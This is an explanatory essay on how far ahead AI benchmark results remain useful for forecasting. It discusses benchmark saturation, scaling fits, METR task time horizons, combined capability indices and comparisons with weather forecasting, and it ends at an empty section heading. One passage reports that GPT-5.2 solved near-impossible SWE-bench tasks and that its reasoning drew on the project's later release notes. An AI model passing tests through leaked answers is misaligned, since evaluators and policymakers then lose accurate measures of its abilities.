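# How Far Ahead AI Capability Evaluations Remain Informative

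## What a benchmark result can say about future systems

An AI capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, such as answer graduate-level science questions or repair faulty software. Developers publish the results when they release a model, and governments and researchers use them to judge how fast AI is advancing. Strictly, a result describes only the system that was tested. Many readers care more about future systems, and about whether one of them will be able to do something dangerous that today's systems cannot. This month's score surely carries some information about next month's models, but presumably stops being informative at some point before 2050.

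Weather forecasters and economists have measured where that happens for their own forecasts. Nobody appears to have published such a measurement for AI benchmarks.

### Benchmarks, scores and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. One of the best known is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task is based on a problem that programmers had already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Two groups of hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken. The model passes the task only if every test passes, and its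 score is the percentage of the 500 tasks it passes.

Between August 2025 and February 2026, the best score on the benchmark rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, more slowly than before. The slowdown may reflect faults in the benchmark rather than slower progress in AI. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct repairs. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of these and solved every other task would score about 84% (our calculation from OpenAI's figures), so the leading models had very little room left for legitimate gains. Scores could also rise without better coding ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning drew on the project's later release notes. OpenAI has stopped reporting the score.

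A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, reached this point in 2026. One sample question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would be large enough to tell them apart. Guessing scores about 25%. In the table on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, the old GPT-3.5 scores 30.56%, while the top three models on September 1, 2026 scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, a spread of about one and a half questions. The leader was released in February, and no newer model in the table had beaten it. Three other models tied at 93.43%, although the most expensive costs about 13 times as much to use as the cheapest. Vals AI, a company that tests models, no longer runs the benchmark on new ones. A separate tester's page, Artificial Analysis'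 *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, lists the newer GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, only 0.85 percentage points above the top score in Vals AI's table.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when statistics cannot reliably tell the top models apart and those models are approaching the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. They measure how tightly the top scores are bunched with an index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth scores divided by the standard error of that gap. An index near 1 means that the gap is small compared with its standard error. Vals AI's five best scores give about 0.97, in the band they label "very high". They did not make this calculation themselves, and it rests on five models and 198 questions. The result also depends on how the questions are counted. Akhtar and colleagues deliberately use the square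 root of the number of questions in place of the full number, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not distort the comparison. Counting all 198 questions gives 0.64, which is only "moderate".

Akhtar and colleagues use the term stagnation when the leading models score close together but well below a benchmark's ceiling. For forecasting, this is very different from saturation, because a new kind of model can still spread the scores out again, while a saturated benchmark has no room for that.

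### Training compute and scaling fits

Some forecasts start from the resources that go into a model, such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train, the most of any model it lists. Its *Trends in AI* page, updated in November 2026, shows that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

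A scaling fit is a curve that researchers fit to smaller or earlier models in order to predict how a larger one will turn out. What it predicts most directly is loss, the error in predicting text that a language model's training is meant to reduce. The standard example is in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained a series of small models by the same method it planned to use for GPT-4, with up to 10,000 times less compute, and fitted the formula

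L(C) = aCᵇ + c

to their losses. Here C is compute and L the final loss. The exponent b is negative, so loss falls as compute grows, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. If b were −0.05, to take a made-up value, every tenfold increase in compute would cut the rest of the loss by about 11%. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, used no partial results from it, and found the final loss very close to the curve.

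In a more recent case, the researchers had the advantage of registering their forecast in advance. The Marin team made the forecast for Delphi, its family of openly released models. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi* page, a curve fitted to the smaller models predicted the largest model's final loss to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than that model's training run.

These results are impressive, but they extrapolate far in compute and hardly at all in time. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 10,000 is nearly six years of progress at the frontier, but OpenAI was forecasting a run that had already started, with a method it had already chosen. A developer who extends such a curve to the models of six years from now has to assume that everyone will still be training models in much the same way. Loss also doesn't show which abilities a model has, so the Delphi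 team needed a further step of curve-fitting to get from compute to benchmark scores.

### When a result becomes a forecast

A benchmark score becomes a forecast when someone bases a plan on it. If a developer tests a model for a dangerous skill in January, finds that the model is far from having it, and schedules the next full test for July, the developer is implicitly forecasting that no model will come close before July. Such forecasts matter because safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), for example, presents the benchmark as part of an effort to "track, evaluate, and forecast" how well models can act on their own, and ties software engineering skill to the "Medium" risk level in the company's safety policy.

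A regulator who asks for one assessment a year is relying on each result to hold for twelve months. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. They suggest that governments agree in advance on observable triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI systems becoming able to complete several-week software projects unaided. That seems sensible, but it only works if someone still has a test that can detect when a trigger has been met.

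Some forecasters extend a past trend. Epoch AI has done this for training compute, projecting to 2030 how many notable models will exceed a given amount. It also includes a conservative and an aggressive scenario, which vary the spending on the largest training run, the number of models per year, and how many of those models come close to the largest in compute.

Benchmark scores are harder to extrapolate in a straight line because they stop at 100%. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At that pace, about seven points a month, they would pass 100% in less than three more months. Before scores reached that limit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and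 withdrew its recommendation. One way around short-lived benchmarks is to combine many of them into a latent capability score, a single estimate of each model's ability. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* page lists 59 benchmarks, with scores for 264 models, that go into the best-known such score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Three questions about one score

People use the same score to answer three questions, and they often slide from one to another without noticing.

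Determining what today's model can do is a matter of measurement. The faulty tests and leaked answers that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified are measurement problems, and they would matter even if AI progress stopped.

A model that doesn't change after training can still score differently on newer material. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 open-source models on 12 sets of dated material, such as patents, court opinions and medical papers. Performance drifted with the date of the material, and not always downwards. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse on newer scientific citations but better on questions about newer news articles. Whether performance rose or fell, old results predicted new ones less well than recent results did. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark with dated problems, the error in predicting the next month's score was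 more than twice as large with a twelve-month-old result as with a one-month-old result. Assuming that the latest yearly score would repeat gave an average error about a third lower than using the mean of all past years.

The work of Thomas and colleagues does not settle what next year's models will do, despite its title. They held the models fixed and let the material change, whereas a forecast about future systems can use the same material but must cover models nobody has built yet. The drift they found was gradual, month by month, but a new model can score twenty points higher than the last one as soon as it is released. Their backtesting method still carries over well. They made each forecast only from data available at a past date and then scored it on what followed.

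### What the weather shows about "informative"

A forecast's lead time is the interval between making it and the date it is about. Forecasts usually get worse as the lead time grows, but they can still be useful. To tell when they have become useless, we need to compare them with a naive forecast, a simple rule that takes no special knowledge. Forecasts are informative if, over many attempts, they miss by less than the naive forecast does.

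Meteorologists have an obvious naive forecast, the normal temperature for the date. Penn State's *Assessing Forecast Accuracy*, a university course page, says a forecast has "skill" if it is more accurate than that. The US government's forecasts of the day's high miss by about 3 to 4 degrees Fahrenheit on average three or four days ahead, and by 5 or 6 seven days ahead. By day nine or ten, forecasts for a specific day often have no skill, and the average for the date is at least as accurate. NOAA's *How Reliable Are Weather Forecasts?*, a US government page for schools, says more roughly that a five-day forecast is right about 90% of the time, and one for ten days or more about half the time.

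Ten days is only a rule of thumb, and the limit varies with the forecasting method. *How Far into the Future Do Weather Prediction Models Have Skill?* (Mass, 2026) finds useful skill to about 8 days for a single run of the American model, 10 for the average of many runs, 11 for the European version, and a day more with machine learning. It measures skill by correlation with what happened, which is a different measure from Penn State's. Results also depend on what is forecast and how. *The Forecast Skill Horizon* (2015), a technical memorandum from the European weather centre, found that forecasts giving a range of outcomes with probabilities beat the historical range for 16 to 23 days, and for considerably longer when the target was an average over a wide area or a stretch of time. In *VistaCast* (2026), a paper on a machine-learning system, the European centre's forecasts lose their advantage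 between days 14 and 19, while the new system keeps one to day 27 on its best variable. The limit therefore depends on the quantity being forecast, the method and the naive forecast used for comparison, and it moves as methods improve.

Economists have borrowed the idea. In *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, Galbraith and Tkacz (2007) looked for the content horizon of economic forecasts, which is the lead time beyond which a forecast carries no more information than the long-run average. They define forecast content as the proportion by which a forecast's mean squared error is smaller than that of the long-run average used as a forecast. They point out that weather services mostly stop publishing forecasts at about the content horizon, whereas many published economic forecasts extend well past theirs.

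Temperatures vary around a normal value, but the best score on a benchmark mostly goes up. The average of past scores is therefore a poor baseline for AI forecasts, and beating it would prove nothing. A fairer baseline is "no change" or "growth at the past average rate". In August 2025, for example, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.9%, and six months later it was 80.9%. A forecast of no change would have missed by 6 points. A forecast of 85% would have been more accurate, missing by about 4 points. A forecast of 90% would have been less accurate, missing by about 9, even though it correctly predicted a rise. One such comparison proves very little, whereas weather forecasters can test their forecasts every day.

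One view is that AI trends remain informative for years. Training compute has grown at a fairly steady pace since 2020, and Sarma and colleagues count compute trends and scaling laws among the inputs with real predictive value. A second view is that trends stop being informative sooner because the way AI improves can change. For example, "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024, and the top score on Epoch AI's index began to rise by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without that ability. A third view is that the record is too patchy to show how long trends remain informative. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and Sarma and colleagues also note that the field lacks forecasts old enough to check.

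## The case that capability trends stay informative for years

People who hold this view accept that individual benchmarks saturate quickly, but they attribute this to the narrow range of difficulty each one covers. The underlying ability of leading models may still be growing steadily. If so, measuring that ability over a wide enough range would produce a trend that could be extrapolated.

In a podcast interview with Filan (2026), *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, David Rein, who helped write the GPQA science questions, said that researchers used to compare the easy benchmarks of 2017 with the much harder ones of 2025 and conclude that AI had improved a lot. But they had no common scale to show how much. Two groups have since built such scales. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, measures ability in human working time. Epoch AI combines the results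 of many benchmarks into a latent capability score.

### Measuring ability in human working time

METR measures an AI system's task time horizon, which is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that the system completes with 50% success. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it usually finishes much faster than the person would.

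To measure this, Kwa, West and colleagues (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025) first collected 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick the shell script out of four file names. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to get a 30-fold speedup from a program that tests trading strategies.

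People with relevant skills then made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that limits the effect of one very slow person. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time themselves.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary for general readers, explains why it makes sense to measure AI ability by how long tasks take people. AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than performing any single step. The leading models of early 2025 almost always succeeded at tasks that take a person less than four minutes, but less than 10% of the time at tasks that take more than about four hours.

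Kwa and colleagues gave each AI model about eight attempts at each task and counted every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model they then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1:

p = σ(β(log T − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. T is the model's task time horizon. When t equals T, the two logarithms cancel and the chance of success is σ(0), or 50%.

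METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* puts the average β on these tasks, which measures how steeply success falls with each doubling of task length, at roughly 0.6. At that value, a model with a two-hour task time horizon would have about a 65% chance of completing a one-hour task, 35% for a four-hour task and 23% for an eight-hour task (our calculation). Success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so the model would still fail many one-hour tasks.

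Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of T against release date for 12 models that were at the frontier when they came out. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a task time horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o1 reached 39 minutes, and its o3, released in 2025, reached 110 minutes. The increase from GPT-2 to o3 is 3,300-fold, or nearly twelve doublings, a range no ordinary benchmark could span. The fitted line has the task time horizon doubling every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days, and it explains at least 96% of the variation. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% made the time horizons four to six times shorter, but the doubling time was almost the same, at 204 days.

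In one check, METR tested whether its trend also held for older models. It first fitted the trend to recent models only, then wrote 66 very short tasks to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which fail at nearly everything longer. The people who wrote these tasks had not seen how AI systems performed on them. The older models fell roughly on the line extended back from the 2023–2025 models. This makes it less likely that the steady growth is an accident of which models METR started with, although it can only show steadiness up to 2025.

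To address the worry that benchmark tasks are too tidy, Kwa and colleagues also scored the longer tasks for "messiness", counting how many of 16 features of real work each had, such as limited resources, changing surroundings and unclear scoring. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But on tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the messier and the tidier tasks. However, no task had more than 8 of the features, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

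### Extending the trend to month-long tasks

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line to a task time horizon of one month, which they count as 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long, so a system that could handle such tasks might also be able to learn a new job. They concluded that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years, if the trend continued and applied to real work. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval starting in mid-2028. The paper gives both mid-2030 and mid-2031 as the end of that interval.

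Going from 110 minutes to 167 hours takes about six and a half doublings, or 3.7 years at 207 days each (our calculation). The central estimate is a little later than this because o3 was already above the trend line.

That gap was a hint of faster growth, since chance alone would rarely put a model as far above the long-run trend as o3 was (p = 0.006). If growth continued at the 2024–2025 rate, models would reach month-long tasks in 2027 or even late 2026. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the faster trend because it rested on only seven models. In September 2025 Rein told Filan that a four-month doubling time had predicted new models much better than the seven-month one, though he also called it "pretty sketchy" to fit such lines to 10 or 15 points. Growth has stayed fast since then. METR (2026) reports about a sixfold rise in the nine months after the first version of the paper.

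People who hold this view can accept that the individual measurements are rough. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. But much of this error is shared by all the models, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy raises every model's score. The slope of the trend is therefore more certain than the estimate for any one model.

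When growth is this steep, errors in the measured level of ability have little effect on forecast dates. METR calculated that if every measurement were ten times too high, a given ability would arrive only about two years later than forecast. Errors in the growth rate matter far more. Starting from o1's time horizon of 39 minutes, Kwa and colleagues estimated that month-long tasks were about 4.8 years away. Halving that time horizon would add only 0.6 years, but doubling the doubling time would add 4.8.

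In its summary, METR was "fairly confident" only that the task time horizon grows by between one and four doublings a year. Over three years, that means anything from 8-fold to 4,096-fold growth, which is too wide a range to be much use as a forecast. The same growth rates give a more useful range of dates, with models reaching month-long tasks between 1.6 and 6.5 years after o3 (our calculation). The case that trends stay informative for years is therefore much more persuasive for forecasts of roughly when an ability will arrive than for forecasts of what models will be able to do on a given day.

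### Other kinds of task

A trend in software might not apply elsewhere, so METR repeated its analysis on nine existing benchmarks. It ran almost no new tests, relying instead on published scores and actual or estimated human times, and it allowed for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Where only a model's overall score was available, METR assumed the usual β of 0.6 and calculated the time horizon that would produce that score. On METR's own software tasks, this shortcut usually gave estimates within 25% of the original method's.

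| Kind of task | Task time horizon of leading models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | about 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving (Tesla's self-driving system) | not comparable | about 20 months |

Capability levels differ enormously between domains, but METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. Computer use looked similar to the other skills, but about two years behind. If that pattern is general, forecasters could extrapolate a trend even for a skill that AI systems can manage only for seconds today.

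The evidence is weaker than for software. For one set of programming problems, METR based the human times on a researcher's memory of how long similar problems had taken him while preparing for job interviews. For questions about videos, length had so little to do with difficulty that METR did not calculate a task time horizon. METR also suspects that people tend to publish benchmarks in fields that are about to improve, which would make progress look more general than it is. Driving, the only real-world activity in the comparison, improved the most slowly.

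### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Timing people is expensive. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to use scores that already exist. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gave each model a single ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and linked them with the same S-shaped curve:

score(m, b) = σ(αᵦ(Cₘ − Dᵦ))

Cₘ is the ability of model m, Dᵦ is the difficulty of benchmark b, and αᵦ is the slope, which is high if the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

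On a made-up benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, GPT-4o (ability 1.77) would score about 10% and GPT-5 (ability 2.65) about 61%. Future models with abilities of 4.0 and 4.5 would score 98.9% and 99.8%, too close together for the benchmark to be useful in comparing them. A harder benchmark could distinguish them, and scores from models tested on both benchmarks would put the results on a single scale.

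Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty would not change the predicted scores, so they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same method with a different numerical scale.

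Although the fit doesn't use release dates, the abilities of the leading models rise roughly linearly over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Dropping benchmarks at random barely changed the result, with a median of 0.54 over 100 trials. The rise also doesn't seem to come mainly from developers training for well-known tests. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers report than on ones they don't, a difference that equals less than three months of progress and could be due to chance.

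The projection runs for three years, to October 2028. At 0.55 units a year, the frontier would gain 1.65 units and reach about 4.4, although a figure caption in the paper gives the gain as 1.8. To make this easier to picture, Ho and colleagues converted abilities into METR's task time horizons, since the two measures agree fairly well (R² = 0.85). They projected a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

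The 17-week figure is rough, because the conversion formula turns 4.4 units into about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks around the clock or 48 working weeks of 40 hours (our calculation). The interval also seems to leave out the possibility of a trend break, a lasting change in the rate of growth. Its top is about 11.5 times its bottom, and the uncertainty in the yearly growth rate would by itself produce almost exactly that ratio over three years.

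### A backtest at a bad moment

Ho and colleagues also tested how the method would have handled such a break. They used only models released before September 2024 to extend the line over the following year. They chose the least favorable date possible, because reasoning models were about to appear and every model that later advanced the frontier was one of them. The forecast was slightly too low.

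This is encouraging for people who hold this view. The old trend still gave a usable forecast a year ahead, even though a new way of building models arrived at a very bad time for the forecast. But this is only one forecast, and a year is much shorter than the three years of their main projection.

They also searched the whole series for the date when growth changed most. The best fit was April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. A forecaster who extended the slower rate for one year past that date would have missed by about 0.34 units, half the error of a forecast of no change (our calculation). So a trend can be wrong about the speed of progress by a factor of two and still be informative compared with a forecast of no change. It would not be informative compared with a forecast of growth at the past average rate, because the two forecasts are the same.

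Detecting a trend break quickly would also help, because forecasters could switch to the new slope without waiting years to discover their mistake. In simulated data with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months. However, their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. The 2024 speed-up, at 1.95 times the earlier rate, fell just short of the method's threshold, although Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four broad measures.

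### Why progress might be steady

Rein did not expect a smooth trend and was "extremely skeptical" of plotting ability against time, because progress seemed to depend on arbitrary decisions by a few companies, such as who got a deal for computer chips. The result changed his mind. He now thinks of the trend as more like an economic model than a benchmark result, with many competing firms each putting in money, chips and researchers under similar constraints. A single decision can look arbitrary while the total still moves smoothly. He described this explanation to Filan as speculation.

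Averaging over tasks has a similar effect. Scores on one benchmark can jump because developers have trained for it, or stall because its answer key is wrong, but scores on 38 benchmarks are unlikely to jump or stall together. Ho and colleagues' combined score also tracked METR's task time horizons better than most single benchmarks did, with an R² of 0.85 against a median of 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough data to compare.

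Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give the most explicit explanation in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that a model's task time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. As long as compute for experiments grows at a constant rate, algorithmic efficiency soon grows at a constant rate too.

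From 2019 to 2025, both compute and the task time horizon grew at roughly constant rates. For that to happen in this model, the link between them has to be a power law, in which multiplying the compute by a given factor always multiplies the task time horizon by the same factor. The conclusion is

growth rate of task time horizon = k × growth rate of compute

where k is a constant. Steady growth in compute would then produce a steady trend in capability, even if nobody could predict the individual discoveries along the way.

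Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but were trained in nearly the same way. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope accounted for 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The relationship leveled off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive.

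Their formula also shows how the trend could fail. If growth in compute halved, a seven-month doubling time would become fourteen months. They worked through a case based on OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. In that case, models reach 50% success on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% success seven years later than the simple trend implies.

### What the argument needs

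The inputs therefore have to keep growing. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* argues that they probably will, and calls extrapolation to 2030 a "strong baseline". On current trends, the largest training run of 2030 would use about 10²⁹ FLOP, on computers costing more than $100 billion. Epoch AI examined the likely obstacles and found enough public human-written text to last until at least 2027, with synthetic data to add to it. It thought electric power was unlikely to be a bottleneck before 2028. Developers could pay for the computers if their revenues kept growing at the recent rate. Construction shows no sign of slowing so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, the record for computing capacity in a single data center doubled every seven months between August 2024 and June 2026.

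80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which is sympathetic to extrapolation, says that investment in compute and research can't keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. By then, either AI will be speeding up its own development or progress will slow. Either outcome would break the trends this reasoning relies on. A forecast made in 2025 had perhaps five years before that point, and one made at the end of 2026 has closer to three or four.

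The shape of the curve also has to stay the same, and past data can't guarantee that. The early part of an S-curve looks like exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues say that when there are no signs of leveling off, it is "essentially impossible" to predict when or whether the task time horizon will plateau. Growth could also become faster than exponential. They expect AI to automate much of AI research once task time horizons reach tens of hours. In addition, a system that could do everything a human expert can would have an infinite task time horizon.

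Another assumption is that one number can stand for many abilities. Ho and colleagues know this isn't strictly true. Anthropic's Claude models did better on programming than their overall ability implied, and worse on a benchmark that uses images. The general trend could be steady while one skill, possibly a dangerous one, ran well ahead of it.

Finally, someone has to keep supplying harder tasks. METR's tasks cover a much wider range than an ordinary benchmark, but by January 2026 METR was short of tasks longer than two hours. Epoch AI can add new benchmarks as old ones saturate, but enough models must be tested on both the old and new ones to keep them on the same scale.

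*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which presents a detailed model of AI progress, gives as its "best guess" that extending trends has a better historical record than relying on intuition alone. It does not claim that trends are certain to continue.

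## The case that the information runs out sooner

Critics of long extrapolations accept that AI has improved quickly, but they doubt for two reasons that old measurements cover what comes next. First, AI keeps improving in new ways, so a trend in what it can already do may miss the abilities that matter later. Second, the tests have changed, so the published results may not form a single trend to extend.

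### Abilities missing from the old lists

*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reprints a table of what AI could do in 2016, taken from an article by Andrew Ng for Harvard Business School Publishing (2016). Ng, who had helped build several leading AI research groups, thought that almost all recent progress was of one type, in which a system takes an input and quickly gives a simple response. The table does not include question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics, which were the abilities that stood out by 2025.

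Even if a forecaster in 2016 had measured every ability in the table perfectly and extended every trend correctly, they would have learned almost nothing about whether AI could write software nine years later.

Economists had made similar mistakes. In 2012 Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come in 20 years, and extrapolated that human-level AI was a century or more away. A year later Frey and Osborne, in an influential estimate of which jobs computers could take over, assumed that computers depend on programmers to write rules for every situation. Neural networks, which learn from examples, overturned that assumption over the following decade. Other economists then described AI as a cheap way of making predictions, which fairly described the systems of 2012 to 2019 but not the generative models that followed.

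Erdil finds the same weakness in a 2024 forecast by Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from an estimate that language models could affect 20% of tasks. A study of computer vision suggested that automation would pay off in 23% of such cases, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Labor savings of 30%, where labor is half the cost, make each of those tasks 15% cheaper, equivalent to a productivity gain of 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives 0.8%, close to the published figure. The calculation holds the 20% estimate fixed for ten years, even though it describes what language models of the time seemed suited to.

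If every model scores close to zero on a benchmark, the results show almost no trend, and a straight line through them may put success decades or even centuries away. Scores can then jump when a new technique arrives, as they did in mathematics when reasoning models appeared.

Erdil concedes that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. The argument is therefore strongest for skills that no model has yet shown, which are often what developers look for when they test for dangerous capabilities. Erdil expects forecasts based on current abilities to be far too low, so the argument gives no reason to expect slow progress.

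For tasks without a usable trend, Erdil would start from the human brain, which proves that a system with its resources can do them. Developers can already match the brain's estimated computing power and the computation in a human upbringing, but they lack a good enough learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most about 10⁴⁵ operations, and Erdil treats each tenfold increase in search effort up to that limit as equally likely to be the one that succeeds. If developers have used 10³⁰ operations so far and reach 10³³ by 2030, they will cover three of the fifteen remaining powers of ten, which gives them a 20% chance of finding such an algorithm by then. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, but adds that the true chance is probably higher because developers have shortcuts that evolution lacked.

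This may be the best anyone can do without a trend, but the answer depends heavily on the assumed limit. By our calculation, a limit of 10³⁶ operations would raise the 20% to 50%.

### One growth curve or several

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, turn the argument about changing sources into a formula for METR's task time horizon, T:

T = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

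Here d is a model's release date, b is the ability of the underlying language model, and r is the extra ability from reasoning, which is zero for models without it. Both b and r follow S-curves, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of S-curves with staggered midpoints grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each curve levels off, and stops growing after the last one does. The straight line on METR's chart could therefore be a coincidence, with gains from reasoning arriving just as gains in the underlying models slowed.

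Fitting the formula to METR's results for 15 leading models puts the midpoint at November 2024 for the underlying models and June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting projection stays close to METR's until about July 2026, then flattens unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

They also fitted a single S-curve, with its midpoint in June 2025. An S-curve reaches half its maximum at its midpoint, and the leading models then had task time horizons of about 100 minutes, so the ceiling was only about 200 minutes (our calculation). METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its results eleven days after the paper's date of February 9, 2026, and a research note by METR (2026) gives that model a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Leaving out every task whose text is public would reduce the figure to 7 hours 11 minutes, still more than twice the ceiling.

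METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that when data cover only the early part of an S-curve, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Ge and colleagues mainly wanted to show how fragile the exponential curve is, and did not offer either of their curves as a firm forecast. We can't tell from METR's chart whether the two-part version is right, because the last model on it dates from May 2026, two months before the projections separate.

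In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) tried four growth curves. All four fitted METR's past results about equally well but gave different dates for future milestones.

| Assumed growth in ability | Month-long tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth in task time horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
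| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The three curves without a ceiling give forecast dates that differ by ten months for month-long tasks and by 31 months for tasks that would take a person 125 years. So past data constrain near forecasts much better than distant ones, provided that growth doesn't level off. Moss first used only METR's newer data, then added the older results after Kwa pointed out that they were available. Even then, Moss found that none of the curves was clearly best.

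### A steady total from changing parts

The reply is that a broad measure can keep rising steadily while its ingredients change. Ge and colleagues' own proof partly supports this, because it shows that growth can continue if new S-curves keep starting. A forecaster then doesn't need to know what the next one will be. The disagreement is then about whether breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning will keep arriving. Ge and colleagues leave that question to others, though they acknowledge that breakthroughs have been common in the past decade.

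The one relevant backtest supports the reply. Ho and colleagues extended a trend from before reasoning models, and the projection was only slightly too low a year later. But they acknowledge that their method ignores what drives the trend, so it can't be used to predict when a source of progress will run out.

A steady total is also of limited use because it doesn't show which abilities will improve. If a broad index had existed in 2016, forecasters might have used it to predict its 2025 value without knowing that the gains would come in programming. An index can't include a new ability until someone writes a test for it, and adding that test changes the index.

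Lewis (2026) suspects in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that such changes have already distorted the record. Around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, researchers released many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. These distinguish stronger models from weaker ones about 1.5 times as sharply as the older benchmarks do. An index that includes them gives more weight to what reasoning models are good at, which could make progress look faster than it was. METR similarly combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and its trend steepens at about the point where the two sets meet.

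Epoch AI's index and METR's measure might therefore both show progress speeding up in 2024 because they share a flaw. WeirdML, a single benchmark without such a join, shows no speed-up. Lewis calls this evidence "far from conclusive", but it does weaken the case for treating the two broad measures as independent evidence.

### Breaks in the public record

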